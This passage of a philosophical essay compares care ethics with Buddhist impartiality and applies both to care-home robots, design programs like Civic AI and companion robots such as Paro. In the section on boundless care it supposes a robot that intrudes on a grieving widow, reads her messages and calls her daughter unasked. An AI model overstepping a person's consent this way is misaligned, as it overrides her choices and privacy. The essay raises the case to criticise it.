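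This argument is about ability as much as affection. A woman in Leeds can't wash a stroke patient in Lima, but his need may still matter as much as her neighbor's, and she may still owe him money. Noddings later accepted part of this. In *Starting at Home*, she endorsed a stronger obligation to distant people and treated caring-about as what motivates people to work for justice, both locally and globally. She still held that nobody can care for everyone in person, and she continued to put the home first because she thought the best social policies are modeled on what the "best families" do.

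Held defends special ties because she thinks theories of rights assume that people are already connected, and that it is caring relations that connect them. She sees families and friendships as small societies inside larger ones, and she hopes similar relations can spread across borders until people in different countries respect each other's rights and look after their environments together. On this view, a daughter who neglects her father to be fair to everyone damages the kind of relation that teaches people to care about fairness.

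Held's argument supports having special ties, but it doesn't establish how far they may outweigh the needs of other people. A society could need devoted daughters and still need them to stop and help a stranger who has collapsed in the corridor.

### The charge of parochialism

Tronto and the political theorist Fiona Robinson objected that Noddings's original position, in which obligation shrinks with distance, gives comfortable carers in rich countries an excuse to ignore how much worse other people live, and why. Tronto and the philosopher Marilyn Friedman also worried that an ethic of care without a wider sense of justice would permit cronyism. Tronto uses "privileged irresponsibility" for a related habit, in which the best-off people pay others to provide care and take no responsibility for its quality.

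Care ethicists have replied to this charge in several ways. Noddings added a theme of justice to rule out arbitrary favoritism. Robinson argues that many supposedly distant people are already tied to us by dependence and vulnerability. If a nurse from the Philippines bathes a family's grandmother, the family is connected to that nurse, and arguably to the children she left at home. Robinson also thinks universal principles usually fail to move anyone to relieve real suffering, so she would rather study existing relations. Other care ethicists adopt the principle of caring for the most vulnerable people anywhere in the world. This is the best answer to the charge, but it also concedes the most, because a carer who follows it ranks people by need and not by closeness.

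These replies mostly concern distance, but a nurse's patients are all within thirty meters of her. If she gives the first bath every morning to a woman from her own village, she can't justify it by saying the others are too far away. She needs to either explain why a shared history is a good reason to favor someone or find a way to keep it from affecting her choices.

### Suffering without an owner

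Buddhists instead ask what could justify preferring anybody, beginning with oneself. The best-known argument is in the eighth chapter of Śāntideva's *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a training manual for bodhisattvas. *The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins 2014) translates the verses and compares three ways of reading them.

Śāntideva starts from the fact that everyone wants happiness and dreads suffering, and asks what is so special about him that he should pursue only his own happiness. An opponent objects that other people's suffering doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva replies that his future suffering doesn't hurt him now either, yet he tries to prevent it, even though the person who will suffer is not strictly the person who acts now. He also asks why the hand protects the foot if each thing should look after only its own pain.

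He then claims that suffering has no owner at all. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, sets out a version of this argument from the philosopher Mark Siderits, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Persons do not ultimately exist.
2. Pain does ultimately exist.
3. Therefore pain exists without belonging to anyone.
4. Pain is bad, so we should remove it.
5. "Person" is only a useful fiction that helps us remove pain, so nobody has a reason to put their own pain first.
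6. Therefore we should remove all pain as quickly as possible, whoever has it.

Śāntideva supports the first step by comparing a person to an army. Just as there is no army beyond its soldiers, horses and elephants, there is no person beyond a body's parts and a series of passing mental events. The second step comes from Abhidharma, an older Buddhist philosophy in which such momentary events are the real constituents of the world. Śāntideva supports the fourth step only by saying that nobody disputes it.

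The fifth step still lets me plan for myself, since I am better placed than anyone else to prevent my own gum disease. But that reason no longer applies when I could relieve more pain by putting someone else first. A daughter's preference for her father would have to be justified in the same way. She may well be the best person to help him, because she knows his habits and he trusts her, but his being her father is not a further reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how the argument could support anything but a universal form of consequentialism.

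### Objections to the argument

The second step is odd for Śāntideva because he belonged to the Madhyamaka school, whose members hold that nothing, including pain, exists ultimately. As Priest and colleagues point out, if we could disregard persons because they exist only by convention, we could disregard suffering for the same reason. Harris suggests that Śāntideva borrowed the premise from his Abhidharma opponents as skillful means, to show that even they ought to be altruists. The argument may have persuaded them, but it gives a modern reader who doesn't share the premise no reason to agree.

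Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, raised a different objection. He argued that the everyday distinction between himself and another person is enough to make selfishness possible, so Śāntideva can rule it out only by denying that persons exist even in the everyday sense. But then there are no bodhisattvas to help anyone, and Williams concluded that Śāntideva had destroyed the bodhisattva path. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, notes that Williams allowed Śāntideva a way out, an everyday conception of the person that doesn't reduce people to their parts, but seemed to assume that this conception must be individualistic. On Harris's account, Wetlesen prefers a holistic conception, in which people count the selves of others as part of their own. This preserves the bodhisattva path but is open to Blum's objection that such concern is a kind of self-love.

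Harris thinks the argument needs less than Williams supposes. Śāntideva can admit that everyday persons exist and still ask what justifies favoring one of them, much as an opponent of racial discrimination can see that people have different skin colors and still deny that the difference matters.

The hardest objection to answer concerns time. I am not strictly identical with the person who will wake up in my bed tomorrow, but if I drink too much tonight, he will have the hangover. Priest and colleagues think this causal link, which I don't have with other people, is what makes it reasonable to plan for oneself.

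Harris argues that this leaves Śāntideva with a dilemma. If Śāntideva says that causal links matter, people have a reason to favor their own future selves. If he says they don't, it is unclear why anyone should care about the future at all. Śāntideva answers that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented. But most people also agree that they may give their own welfare somewhat more weight. Harris argues that Śāntideva can't use non-self to discredit only the second belief, since both probably depend on thinking that suffering happens to somebody. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only in flashes, connected to no other mental events, and finds that he has no intuition about whether anyone ought to prevent it.

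If causal links can justify prudence, they may also justify some partiality to other people. The daughter's visits affect how her father sleeps, what he remembers the next day and whether he eats. The two streams of events that make up their lives have affected each other since she was born. A Buddhist who allows that I may favor my own future because of such links has little reason to forbid her to favor her father, though the links between two people are looser than those within one life. This view is close to the care ethicists' idea of the relational self.

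### Is it an argument at all?

The verses about ownerless suffering may not be Śāntideva's. An earlier and much shorter version of the text survives, attributed to Akṣayamati, which may be another name for Śāntideva. Priest and colleagues report that it contains the comparison with the hand and the foot but not the verses about ownerless suffering, which a later editor seems to have added. In the shorter version the reader learns to identify with other people as parts of one world, whereas in the longer version he learns to give up the standpoint of a self altogether. Priest and colleagues say it isn't obvious that the two can be reconciled, although Indian and Tibetan commentators treated them as a unity.

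The editor also moved much of this material from a chapter on effort to one on meditation, which supports reading it as an exercise. On that reading, Śāntideva assumes that equal concern is good and shows the reader how to develop it. Harris leaned toward this view in 2011, after finding that none of the reconstructions of the argument worked. He reversed his approach in a later essay, arguing that the meditations earlier in the chapter supply a premise the argument needs.

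The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator Gyaltsab Je (rGyal tshab) read the verses as an argument about rationality. On his reading, suffering is bad wherever it occurs, so anyone who wants to favor himself must point to a relevant difference between himself and others. The only relevant fact is that a being can suffer, and in that respect everyone is alike.

This version needs no theory about whether persons exist, and it shows where care ethicists disagree with it. If the daughter is asked what is so special about her father, she can say that he is her father. A care ethicist regards that as a relevant difference, while Gyaltsab Je would say that her answer describes her attachments, not his pain. The verses don't settle this, because Śāntideva aimed them at people who put themselves first, and the daughter, who may have given up her own evening to come, isn't doing that.

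### The bandits and the mothers

Buddhaghosa describes the training in *The Divine Abidings*, a chapter of his *Path of Purification*. A monk who wants to develop loving-kindness starts with himself, because his own wish to be happy shows him what other beings want. He goes on to a teacher he respects, then a very dear friend, then someone neutral and finally an enemy. He doesn't begin with the dear friend, because he will feel like weeping if the slightest thing goes wrong for the friend.

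To test whether the monk has succeeded, Buddhaghosa imagines him sitting with a friend, a neutral person and an enemy when bandits arrive. They demand one of the four to kill, so that they can offer the blood from his throat. If the monk thinks they should take the enemy, he fails. He also fails if he thinks they should take him, because he is still wishing harm on one person for the sake of the rest. He passes only if he would not hand over any of the four.

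The ban on offering himself is surprising in a tradition full of heroic self-sacrifice. A few pages earlier, Buddhaghosa praises the Buddha because, in a past life as an elephant, he cut off his own tusks and gave them to the hunter who had shot him. The ban is consistent with Gilligan's view that mature carers include themselves among the people they care for.

Buddhaghosa is testing the monk's state of mind and doesn't say what the monk should tell the bandits. A nurse with three patients calling can't pass this test by refusing to choose, because all three would then wait. But she can go to one first without wishing harm on the other two. The monk's perfect impartiality is therefore compatible with helping patients in some order, though it doesn't determine what that order should be.

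If the monk still resents his enemy, Buddhaghosa tells him to remember that in some past life this person was his mother, who carried him in the womb for ten months, wiped away his snot without disgust and bounced him on her lap. The same person was also once his father, who risked death in battle and at sea to feed him.

Tibetan teachers build a longer sequence on the same idea. Sangye Khadro (2020), in *Immeasurable equanimity*, describes the first stage. The meditator pictures a friend, an enemy and a stranger and asks why she feels so differently about them. She usually finds that the friend is someone who is nice to her, and then recalls how easily people move between the groups. One woman at such a session said she had put her husband in all three. Once the meditator feels equally toward all three, she thinks of all beings as her mother, considers their kindness and wishes to repay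 it.

The meditation works only because people feel more for their mothers than for strangers. It starts with the kind of special tie that care ethicists defend and extends that feeling to everyone else. But the appeal to past lives doesn't favor love over hatred. As Sangye Khadro acknowledges, if everyone has been my mother, everyone has also been my enemy, and we have killed each other. That history is a good reason not to treat present labels like "friend" and "enemy" as fixed, but it is a weaker reason for gratitude. Also, not everyone can use their mother as the example. The Tibetan teacher Khenpo Ngawang Pelzang thought that a mother is only ever kind, while Mingyur Rinpoche, who teaches in the West, suggests choosing someone else if thinking of one's mother doesn't bring up love.

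Thupten Jinpa, whom Sangye Khadro quotes, played down the equanimity step in his compassion course because some people took it as permission to neglect their children. He says the aim is to come to love a stranger's children as much as one's own, without loving one's own any less.

### Equanimity inside a loving relationship

Emily McRae, a philosopher who works on Tibetan Buddhism, argues that the right kind of impartiality belongs in close relationships. In *Equanimity and Intimacy*, McRae (2013) criticizes several methods that Western philosophers have recommended for becoming impartial. She prefers Friedman's proposal, in which people discover and correct their biases through dialogue with others. But she thinks this dialogue depends on a more basic practice of equanimity, which she takes from Pelzang and the nineteenth-century master Patrul Rinpoche. She holds that this practice is psychologically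 feasible and central to loving relationships.

McRae's later paper, *Equanimity and the Moral Virtue of Open-Mindedness* (2016), defines equanimity as freedom from habits of craving, such as neediness and infatuation, and habits of aversion, such as resentment and hostility. She discusses a case from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in which a woman tells her parents that she is thinking of divorce. They have always supported her, but now they call her selfish. They have stayed together through a miserable marriage, and if her divorce is reasonable, they may have wasted much of their lives. McRae points out that the parents love their daughter, but can't hear what she is telling them because they can't bear an unflattering story about themselves.

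The case shows why dialogue alone may not be enough. These parents are already in dialogue with somebody they love, and it is going badly. The same could happen to a daughter at her father's bedside. If she thinks only she understands him, she may not listen when a nurse says that he would rather feed himself. More equanimity would make her a better daughter, and McRae's definition does not require her to visit him less.

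McRae therefore resolves much of the conflict. Noddings also wants the carer to set aside her own projects so that she can take in what the other person feels, and someone full of neediness or resentment can't do that. If impartiality means seeing people without these distortions, care ethicists have good reason to want it.

The traditions still disagree about who should get help when it is scarce. Sangye Khadro compares equanimity to a good doctor who gives the same degree of care to each of ten people in the waiting room. The comparison works if the doctor has time for all ten, but it doesn't show whom to leave out if she has time for only nine and one of the ten is her brother. If she had equal concern for them all, she would leave out whoever needed her least, even if that were her brother. A care ethicist might let her see him ahead of a stranger whose need was slightly greater, but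 not if the stranger were bleeding. A nurse can use judgment to decide how large a difference in need is acceptable, but anyone who programs a robot to do the same job has to specify it as a number.

### Three calls at once

Suppose that a robot works nights in a care home and three residents call at the same moment, while the only nurse is busy upstairs. The robot can alert her, but it still has to decide where to go. Harold moved in yesterday and feels short of breath. Ruth has known the robot for two years and needs help getting to the toilet. Elsie has spent even more time with it than Ruth has, and she can't find her glasses. The robot scores urgency from 0 to 10. It also scores closeness from 0 to 10, based on the hours it has spent with each resident. All these numbers are invented. It goes first to the resident with the highest priority:

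priority = urgency + (*w* × closeness)

The closeness weight, *w*, sets how many points of urgency one point of closeness is worth. At *w* = 0, everyone's urgency counts equally and history has no effect.

| Resident | Urgency | Closeness | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Ruth | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Elsie | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

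With equal weights the robot goes to Harold, then Ruth, then Elsie. A closeness weight of 0.2 doesn't change the order. Ruth ties with Harold when 6 + 9*w* = 8 + *w*, which gives *w* = 0.25. In general, a closer resident overtakes a more urgent one when *w* exceeds the difference in urgency divided by the difference in closeness. Elsie overtakes Harold when *w* exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56, and Ruth when it exceeds 3.

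In this home, any weight above 0.25 sends the robot to the toilet call while Harold struggles to breathe, though a designer might easily think of 0.25 as a modest allowance for friendship. At a weight of 1, Harold also waits for Elsie's glasses. I doubt any care ethicist would accept either result, since Harold is near, in need and able to respond, which is all that Noddings required. A safer rule would let closeness decide only between calls whose urgency differs by less than a point. Harold would then come first however long the others had known the robot, and a tie between Ruth and someone newer would go to Ruth.

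The robot's history with someone can also affect the urgency score. After two years it may know that Ruth never rings until she is desperate, and it would be foolish to ignore this. Because this is evidence about her need, it belongs under urgency, and a Buddhist could accept it as readily as a care ethicist. But the robot knows nothing similar about Harold. If he plays down his symptoms and the robot has no record of his normal breathing, it may score him at 5 and put Ruth first even at *w* = 0. It would then be favoring the people it knows, although the programmer has given everyone equal weight.

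### Near ones by assignment

Ruth is close to the robot because a manager assigned it to her corridor. If the manager had put it on the floor below, someone else would have a 9. A tie that arises this way can still justify putting one person before others. A nurse's patients also come to her through a rota, and nobody chooses their parents. Care ethicists have never required that people choose their ties. A nurse who accepts an assignment takes responsibility for the patients on it, and they have a claim on her that patients elsewhere don't.

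The robot's case differs because little of the tie belongs to the robot. A nurse who has looked after Ruth for two years has usually changed a little because of her, and the nurse can't pass that change on to a replacement. But the home can copy the robot's record of Ruth to another machine in a minute, and the new robot will be exactly as "close" to her as the old one was. A manager could also give every resident a 10 for closeness, which would add the same amount to each resident's score and leave the order unchanged. Or the home could sell high closeness scores to families as a premium service, which is the cronyism that Friedman and Tronto feared.

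Held's defense of special ties is much weaker for a robot, because favoring Ruth doesn't teach it to care about fairness and it loses no part of itself if it stops. But the relationship still matters for Ruth. She has learned to rely on this robot, it lifts her the way she likes, and a replacement might frighten her. These are good reasons for the home to keep the same robot on her corridor, but they don't give her a claim to its help ahead of a man who can't breathe.

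A Buddhist will have less to give up. Sangye Khadro teaches that "friend" and "stranger" are labels produced by changing conditions, and a staffing plan is an unusually clear example of one. Yet much of Śāntideva's argument doesn't apply to a robot, because he wrote to talk people out of loving themselves too much. A robot isn't partial until someone makes it so, whether by adding a closeness term or by training it on data that covers some people better than others. The part of the argument that still matters is the premise that suffering should be prevented. Śāntideva relied on everyone agreeing with that premise, but a robot's designers would have to write it in.

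Impartiality also makes it hard to justify assigning the robot to one corridor. If suffering counts equally wherever it occurs, Ruth's corridor has no special claim on the robot, and somebody in the next building is probably worse off. Siderits's explanation of prudence suggests an answer. Each of us looks after one future self because we are well placed to do it, and a robot can look after one corridor for the same reason. The assignment is then a practical arrangement, and the home should suspend it whenever the robot could clearly do more good elsewhere, for example during a fire on another floor.

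In an emergency, a care ethicist and a Buddhist would probably both send the robot to Harold. The choice is harder on a quiet afternoon, when nobody has called and the robot has half an hour to keep someone company. Urgency is then zero for everyone, so any closeness weight above zero sends the robot to Elsie, who has the top score. The visit adds to her hours, so she gets the next free half hour as well, and Harold never gets the visits that would raise his own score. A care ethicist who values relationships should dislike this almost as much as a Buddhist would, since Harold can't form a tie with a robot that spends its free time only with residents who already have one.

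## Does care need a relationship, or can it extend to all beings?

Suppose the care home changes its rules so that Harold gets his share of the robot's free afternoons. The robot finds him alone and offers to read him the newspaper, but he turns his chair to face the window. On Noddings's account, the robot has not cared for him, and a kind nurse who got the same response would not have either. A Buddhist who practices karuṇā needs no response from Harold, because she can wish him free of suffering without his knowing.

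### Does the cared-for have to notice?

In 1984 Noddings put her condition as a formula, which Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, examines under the name "the recognition claim." W and X are in a caring relation if and only if:

1. W cares for X, with the engrossment and shift of motive that Noddings describes.
2. X recognizes that W cares for X.

Noddings doesn't require the person cared for to be grateful. He may respond by smiling and nodding, asking another question or returning to a shared project with new energy. She also counts an infant's smiles and wriggles as a response to his mother's care. Her condition is therefore looser than van Wynsberghe's reciprocity, which requires an intentional signal, though a patient in a coma meets neither condition.

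If the second condition fails, the carer may have done nothing wrong. Noddings allows that X may be paranoid, or that no amount of care could reach him. Caring has then been "only partly actualized," and the two people do not have a caring relation.

Noddings gives two reasons for making so much depend on the response of the person cared for. It tells the carer how she is doing, and it keeps her going. Mothers get worn down when their infants can't respond normally, and so do teachers whose students never react. The philosopher Michael Slote thought it odd to give people moral credit for accepting care, since the carer makes the effort. Noddings replied in *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999) that acknowledging what recipients contribute may be the heart of care theory. She wanted to start with the caring relation as a basic good and consider caring as a personal virtue second.

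Both reasons show that a response is valuable, but neither shows that care requires one. The mother of an unresponsive infant is exhausted because she has been caring for him. Bennett adds that the response can take so many forms that a carer could hardly know whether she had received it. A student may work harder because his teacher cares about him, or because he has an exam. Noddings also admits that people sometimes act as though they feel cared for when they don't. A patient might smile at the nurse so that she will leave.

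Bennett argues convincingly that Tronto doesn't support Noddings's condition, although Eva Kittay, who accepts the condition, reads Tronto as supporting it. Tronto wrote in 1993 that only the response of the person cared for can show whether the care has met their needs. By 2013 she had broadened this view so that the response may come from a person, an animal, a plant or an environment, and if the receiver can't respond, someone else who is well placed can judge the result. The judge asks whether and how well the care met the need, and what the receiver needs now.

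For Tronto, then, the response is a measure of how well care was given. A nurse who turns an unconscious man has cared for him, and a colleague can check his skin for sores to see how well. The robot's visit to Harold was also care, though it went badly, and the robot could use his response to do better tomorrow by knocking and asking first.

Tronto's version is much easier to build into a machine, because a designer can use a poor result to improve the next attempt. But it lets people other than Harold judge the care he gets. A manager who has paid for the robot may decide that Harold turned to the window to enjoy the view. Noddings's condition is too strict as a definition of care, but it prevents the manager from declaring the visit a success on Harold's behalf.

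### Compassion without an object

The *Great Treatise on the Perfection of Wisdom*, a huge Mahāyāna commentary that survives in Chinese, gives almost the opposite account. The translation in Wisdom Library's *Maha Prajnaparamita Sastra* describes a monk who fills his mind with loving-kindness, free of hostility and malice, and then extends it to the beings of all the universes to the east. The exercise is not weakened by the fact that these beings will never know about it.

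Watanabe (2015), in *Compassion (Karuṇā) and Pity (Anukampā) in Mahāyāna Sūtras*, explains that the treatise distinguishes three grades of compassion by what each is directed at. Miao adds who has each grade. The last column applies the grades to the nurse washing the man who had a stroke.

| Directed at | Who has it | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Living beings | Ordinary people, and Buddhist practitioners at first | The nurse sees a frightened man and wants to help him |
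| Phenomena | More advanced practitioners, including bodhisattvas | She sees pain and fear arising from their causes, with no fixed self behind them |
| No object | Buddhas | She helps without any thought of a helper or a person helped |

The second grade of compassion resembles Śāntideva's idea that suffering has no owner. The third comes from a direct experience of emptiness, and Watanabe reports that people who have this compassion are said to practice it neither for their own sake nor for anyone else's. All three grades involve a sense of equality, but Miao argues that the first can't be fully equal because someone who still divides the world into self and others will tend to have favorites.

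Noddings's formula needs both a W and an X. In the treatise, compassion improves as the helper stops seeing first X and then W as separate things. These grades describe how the helper understands the situation, and a Buddha is also supposed to be the best of all at fitting help to the individual, so it would be unfair for a care ethicist to conclude that the highest compassion has lost sight of the patient. The two accounts differ mainly in that none of the three grades depends on the patient's response, so a nurse could reach the second grade and still use water that is too cold.

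The word karuṇā may once have had more to do with the sufferer. Watanabe gives its original meaning as "lamentation" or "plaintive cry" and cites dictionaries that connect it with verbs for hurting and calling, though Garfield links it to a root meaning "to act." Etymology can't settle what compassion is, but a cry comes from someone who wants to be heard, and Buddhists picture Guanyin as the one who hears it. Buddhists therefore have good reasons in their own tradition to care whether a person has asked for help.

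The treatise reserves the third grade of compassion for those who have understood emptiness. A robot does not qualify just because it has no sense of self to overcome, since a radiator has none either. A machine that has never had a concept of self or other has not understood anything about them.

### A steward for one place

Two current programs for AI differ in a similar way. The first is the 6-Pack of Care, by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In a speech in Oxford, Tang (2026) described it as six design principles that draw on Tronto's care ethics. Their project, Civic AI, pairs each principle with a question. The last column gives an invented example of how a care home might answer each question.

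| Principle | Question | In a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What do the people closest to the problem see that institutions miss? | Residents and night staff report what goes wrong after dark |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? | The contract names a manager and sets money aside for compensation |
| Competence | Does the system work in practice and fail safely? | An auditor checks a sample of the robot's decisions |
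| Responsiveness | Can the people affected contest a result and force a repair? | A resident can get the robot's night visits stopped |
| Solidarity | Do the surrounding rules reward cooperation and let people leave? | The home can change suppliers without losing its records |
| Symbiosis | Does the system stay local and temporary? | The robot's license covers one home and expires on a fixed date |

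The first five follow Tronto's five phases, including caring with, which she added later. Tang and Green added the sixth. They think Tronto explains how care works within a community, but not what would stop many caring systems from competing until one of them controlled everything.

Civic AI states that the 6-Pack "does not ask AI to feel care," or even to simulate it. AI's role is to translate, find patterns in what people say and coordinate their work. During a flood, the system would not comfort people itself but would tell the community where the water is rising and which neighbors need evacuating, so that people who know them can reach them. In a care home, it would tell a nurse that Harold has been alone since lunch. The caring relationship would remain between Harold and the nurse, so this approach does not depend on whether he could have one with a robot.

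The program does tie each system to a community. Tang and Green call a system a *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or grove, and the project's manifesto proposes a "hyper-local, parochial moral scope" (Civic AI). Under the sixth principle in Civic AI, no system may widen its scope without new authority and local consent. In one example, a system helps a river community for six weeks after a flood. It passes a housing problem that crosses the local boundary to a regional system, and in the sixth week it gives its maps and records to the housing office and shuts down.

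Civic AI recommends parochialism even though it builds on Tronto, who named parochialism as one of the two great dangers in care. In support of Tang and Green's position, Tang cites Tronto's warning that colonialism "operates as a discourse of care," meaning that colonizers could present their rule as looking after people who had never asked for it. A system that must get local consent before it expands can't easily do the same. Civic AI also holds that care is always for something specific, as a gardener tends a particular garden rather than the whole biosphere.

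### What happens to outsiders?

Taiwan's campaign against scam advertisements, which Tang and Green use as a model, shows both sides of this. A representative group of 447 citizens discussed how to deal with advertisements that used AI to impersonate people, and Taiwan then made platforms jointly liable for such advertisements. Tang reports that they fell by 94 percent within a year, and credits giving people a voice more than better filters.

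But Civic AI cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had rerouted some of the advertisements to nearby places without the same rules. The project presents this as progress, because Japan is now hurrying to pass a similar law. In the meantime, people in Japan received scams that Taiwan no longer allowed, and they had no seat in the assembly that made the decision. The assembly did nothing wrong by protecting its own citizens, but someone whose only job was to care for Taiwan would not have counted the harm to people in Japan as a failure.

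Tang and Green give outsiders some protection by having neighboring systems sign treaties, share safety warnings and pass on problems they can't solve locally. Civic AI concedes that "boundedness can become insularity," and that it is still unclear who should draw the boundary of "local" and who may escalate a problem. These questions are hard even for one building. If a visitor collapses on the pavement outside the care home, a robot licensed to serve the residents should obviously call an ambulance. The residents would have to decide beforehand whether it should also leave a resident half-washed to go and help, and the visitor would have no say in that decision.

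A different problem arises if every place gets its own steward. Botao Amber Hu (2026) held a speculative design workshop in which fifteen participants imagined an AI steward for every shared resource, from a family to a forest. In the futures they described, the stewards came into conflict where their territories overlapped, and people got caught between them. The workshop can't predict how often that would happen, but it could happen if a family's system recommended bringing a father home for his last week while the hospital's system recommended keeping him in, even with each faithfully serving its own community.

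The principle of responsiveness also has gaps. Civic AI measures it by "trust-under-loss", which is whether the people affected by a bad outcome find the system more trustworthy after an attempted repair than they did before. This fits Tronto's view that care can continue after going wrong. But the measure leaves out everyone who can't answer a survey, including many people with dementia, unless somebody answers for them. A skillful apology might also raise the score without improving the care.

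Finally, shutting a system down on schedule may be bad for someone who has come to rely on it. Civic AI treats shutdown as a success, since a community that can't manage without its steward has become dependent. A replacement steward receives the institutional records but not the private histories of interaction. In the flood example, individuals can choose to transfer their own data. Without a similar choice, Ruth's next robot would have the home's rules but no record of how she likes to be lifted.

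### What happens to people who never asked?

The other program, from Laukkonen and colleagues, is boundless care. They want an AI that cares about everyone and gets better at relieving suffering as it grows more capable. So far they have tested this only as a prompt.

This program extends care to everyone. The visitor on the pavement matters as much as any resident, and so does a person in Japan who receives a scam advertisement that Taiwan has banned. A system with boundless care would have counted rerouting such advertisements as a failure from the start.

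Its weakness is that people don't have to ask for its help. Suppose a widow cries in her room most evenings and has never called for help. A robot that treats her distress as an error to correct has a reason to go in. A more capable robot might hear her through the wall, and one more capable still might read her messages and call her daughter. She might hate all of this, even if each step came from more compassion and better information.

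The system also makes more mistakes as it grows, even if its accuracy stays the same. If it intrudes on someone's private grief once in every hundred resident-nights, a home with 40 residents will have about three unwanted visits a week. The same system will make about 50 unwanted visits a night if the company connects it to 5,000 flats, and the people living there may not know whom to complain to.

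Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that compassion can go wrong. They warn against helpers who become attached to the idea of themselves as "the helper," and they would let people revise the AI's written constitution. But they mention revising it only when the AI has become too cautious or lacks compassion, not when it helps too much.

The monk who sends loving-kindness to the universes in the east avoids this problem because he doesn't do anything to anyone there. Buddhists developed boundless compassion as a training for people who could help only a few others at a time, and who learned a good deal about them while helping them. In a machine that acts on whatever it detects, boundless concern becomes a kind of authority over everyone within range of its sensors.

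Engineers could separate the two. The robot could notice the widow's crying and give it full weight, but knock and ask before going in. If she says no, it would leave, and a nurse might mention the next morning that the offer stands. The robot would need an exception for emergencies, since someone who has collapsed can't give permission. This design would address much of what Tang fears about uninvited care without requiring the robot to ignore people outside its corridor. It would also give the widow's answer a role it doesn't have in the three grades of compassion.

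Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a Tibetan Buddhist monk and scholar, told Green that he had been more scared than hopeful about AI until she and Tang introduced him to their program of small systems that help people build healthy relationships (Sangpo and Green (2026), in *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI*). He bases compassion on seeing everyone as equal, which might seem to favor a machine whose care extends to all beings, but he also said that there is "no universal compassionate approach," because a good response depends on the person and the situation.

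### Does it matter that a machine feels nothing?

Both programs leave open whether a machine could care in the full sense. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) argues that it couldn't. According to Miao, they hold that robots may seem to care for old people but do not understand human vulnerability, and that replacing real social contact with robots is unethical. Respess's *Care Norms and Carebots* (2026) makes a similar argument from care ethics. It describes empathy as a felt acknowledgment that both people are vulnerable, and warns that anyone who accepts the mere appearance of emotion could end up endorsing "sociopathic caregiving."

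Sangpo objects that compassion is "a way of being" and not a skill. He thinks the care a person has received leaves an imprint on her mind, which shapes what she does when someone else suffers. Her intention is a deep concern developed through experience, whereas an AI has information about compassion and can behave accordingly. He therefore thinks real compassion would be very difficult for an AI. He also worries that an AI would always soothe people, but a compassionate person sometimes has to be firm for the sake of a long-term benefit. Better training might stop an AI from always soothing people, and Green pointed out to him that some systems can already recognize pain in a face. But better behavior wouldn't answer Sangpo's first objection, which is about where compassion comes from.

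Miao replies that Buddhists shouldn't require an inner self behind compassionate acts, because the doctrine of non-self denies that people have one either. By this reasoning, the moral test for a robot is whether it reliably detects and reduces suffering.

This reply is not enough to support Miao's position, because Buddhists who deny that the nurse has a permanent self still think she has feelings and intentions, and a robot may lack those too. Sangpo also accepts non-self, yet he holds that felt experience must drive compassion. Miao also writes that Buddhist compassion must be motivated by *bodhicitta*, the aspiration to awaken for the sake of others, which is hard to reconcile with judging a robot by its behavior alone.

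How much this matters depends on the job. A patient who wants to get from his bed to a chair loses little if the lift feels nothing, as long as nobody has told him that it does. But if a company sells his daughter a robot that will "love him when you can't be there," it is promising the one thing that Sangpo and Respess think is missing. For Noddings, such a robot reverses the case of the unresponsive infant. The old man may recognize the robot's actions as care and respond with real pleasure, so her second condition appears to hold, but the first fails because the robot doesn't care.

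### What could a robotic seal show?

Companion robots in care homes are a real example of this reversed case. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, distinguish companion robots, which talk or play with people to relieve loneliness or slow cognitive decline, from service robots, which lift, feed or monitor people. The best-known companion robot is Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan that moves and makes noises when stroked.

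Suppose a woman with dementia holds Paro every afternoon and becomes calmer. A trial that randomly assigns enough residents to Paro or their usual routine can establish whether the seal caused the change. For a Buddhist who wants less suffering in the home, this evidence matters most, and it would also help Tronto's well-placed observer judge the result. It is weak evidence of a relationship, because a warm blanket might calm her too.

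Comparing Paro with the same seal switched off is more informative. Both are soft and have the same face, so any difference must come from how the working seal responds. If residents talk to it more, the exchange matters to them, or at least the movement holds their attention. Even then, the researchers would have measured only the residents' side of a relationship. They could learn whether the woman felt attended to, but they couldn't determine from her mood scores whether Paro was attending to her.

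She may also be giving care rather than receiving it. Respess notes that many elderly users try to help robots that seem lost or confused, and scold people who hurt the robots. A woman who rocks the robot seal Paro and tells it not to be frightened is behaving like Noddings's one-caring, and the seal's wriggle is the sort of response that Noddings thought sustains a carer. For someone whom others have washed and fed for years, the chance to look after something might be most of the benefit. If so, the seal calms her because she believes, or half believes, that it needs her.

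A researcher interested in relationships would also count visits from people. Voinea and Wangmo report a fear, which they trace to the Sparrows among others, that carers who rely on robots will neglect the human bond. A trial of several months could test this by recording how long nurses and relatives spend with each resident. Paro might give a resident's shy grandson something to talk about and lead him to stay for an hour. Or the nurses might see that the resident is quiet and go to someone else. Her mood could then improve even though she saw fewer people each week.

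## How does each tradition treat dependency and the people who do the caring?

When Paro keeps a resident calm, the nurse may leave to change someone else's sheets at the end of a ten-hour shift. She has needs of her own, but *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of care robots have largely ignored the views of nursing staff. Care ethicists have a detailed theory of what society owes her. Buddhists have said less about carers as a group, though an old story about a sick monk comes close to the same theory.

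### Kittay's argument from dependency

Eva Kittay set out the theory in *Love's Labor* (1999). She wanted to understand why women in the United States remained unequal after removing the legal barriers to equality. Part of her answer was that some women could give up caring only because other women took it over. She also drew on her experience with her daughter Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, can't speak, and needs help with everything. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay describes Sesha at forty as loving music, bathing, good food and people.

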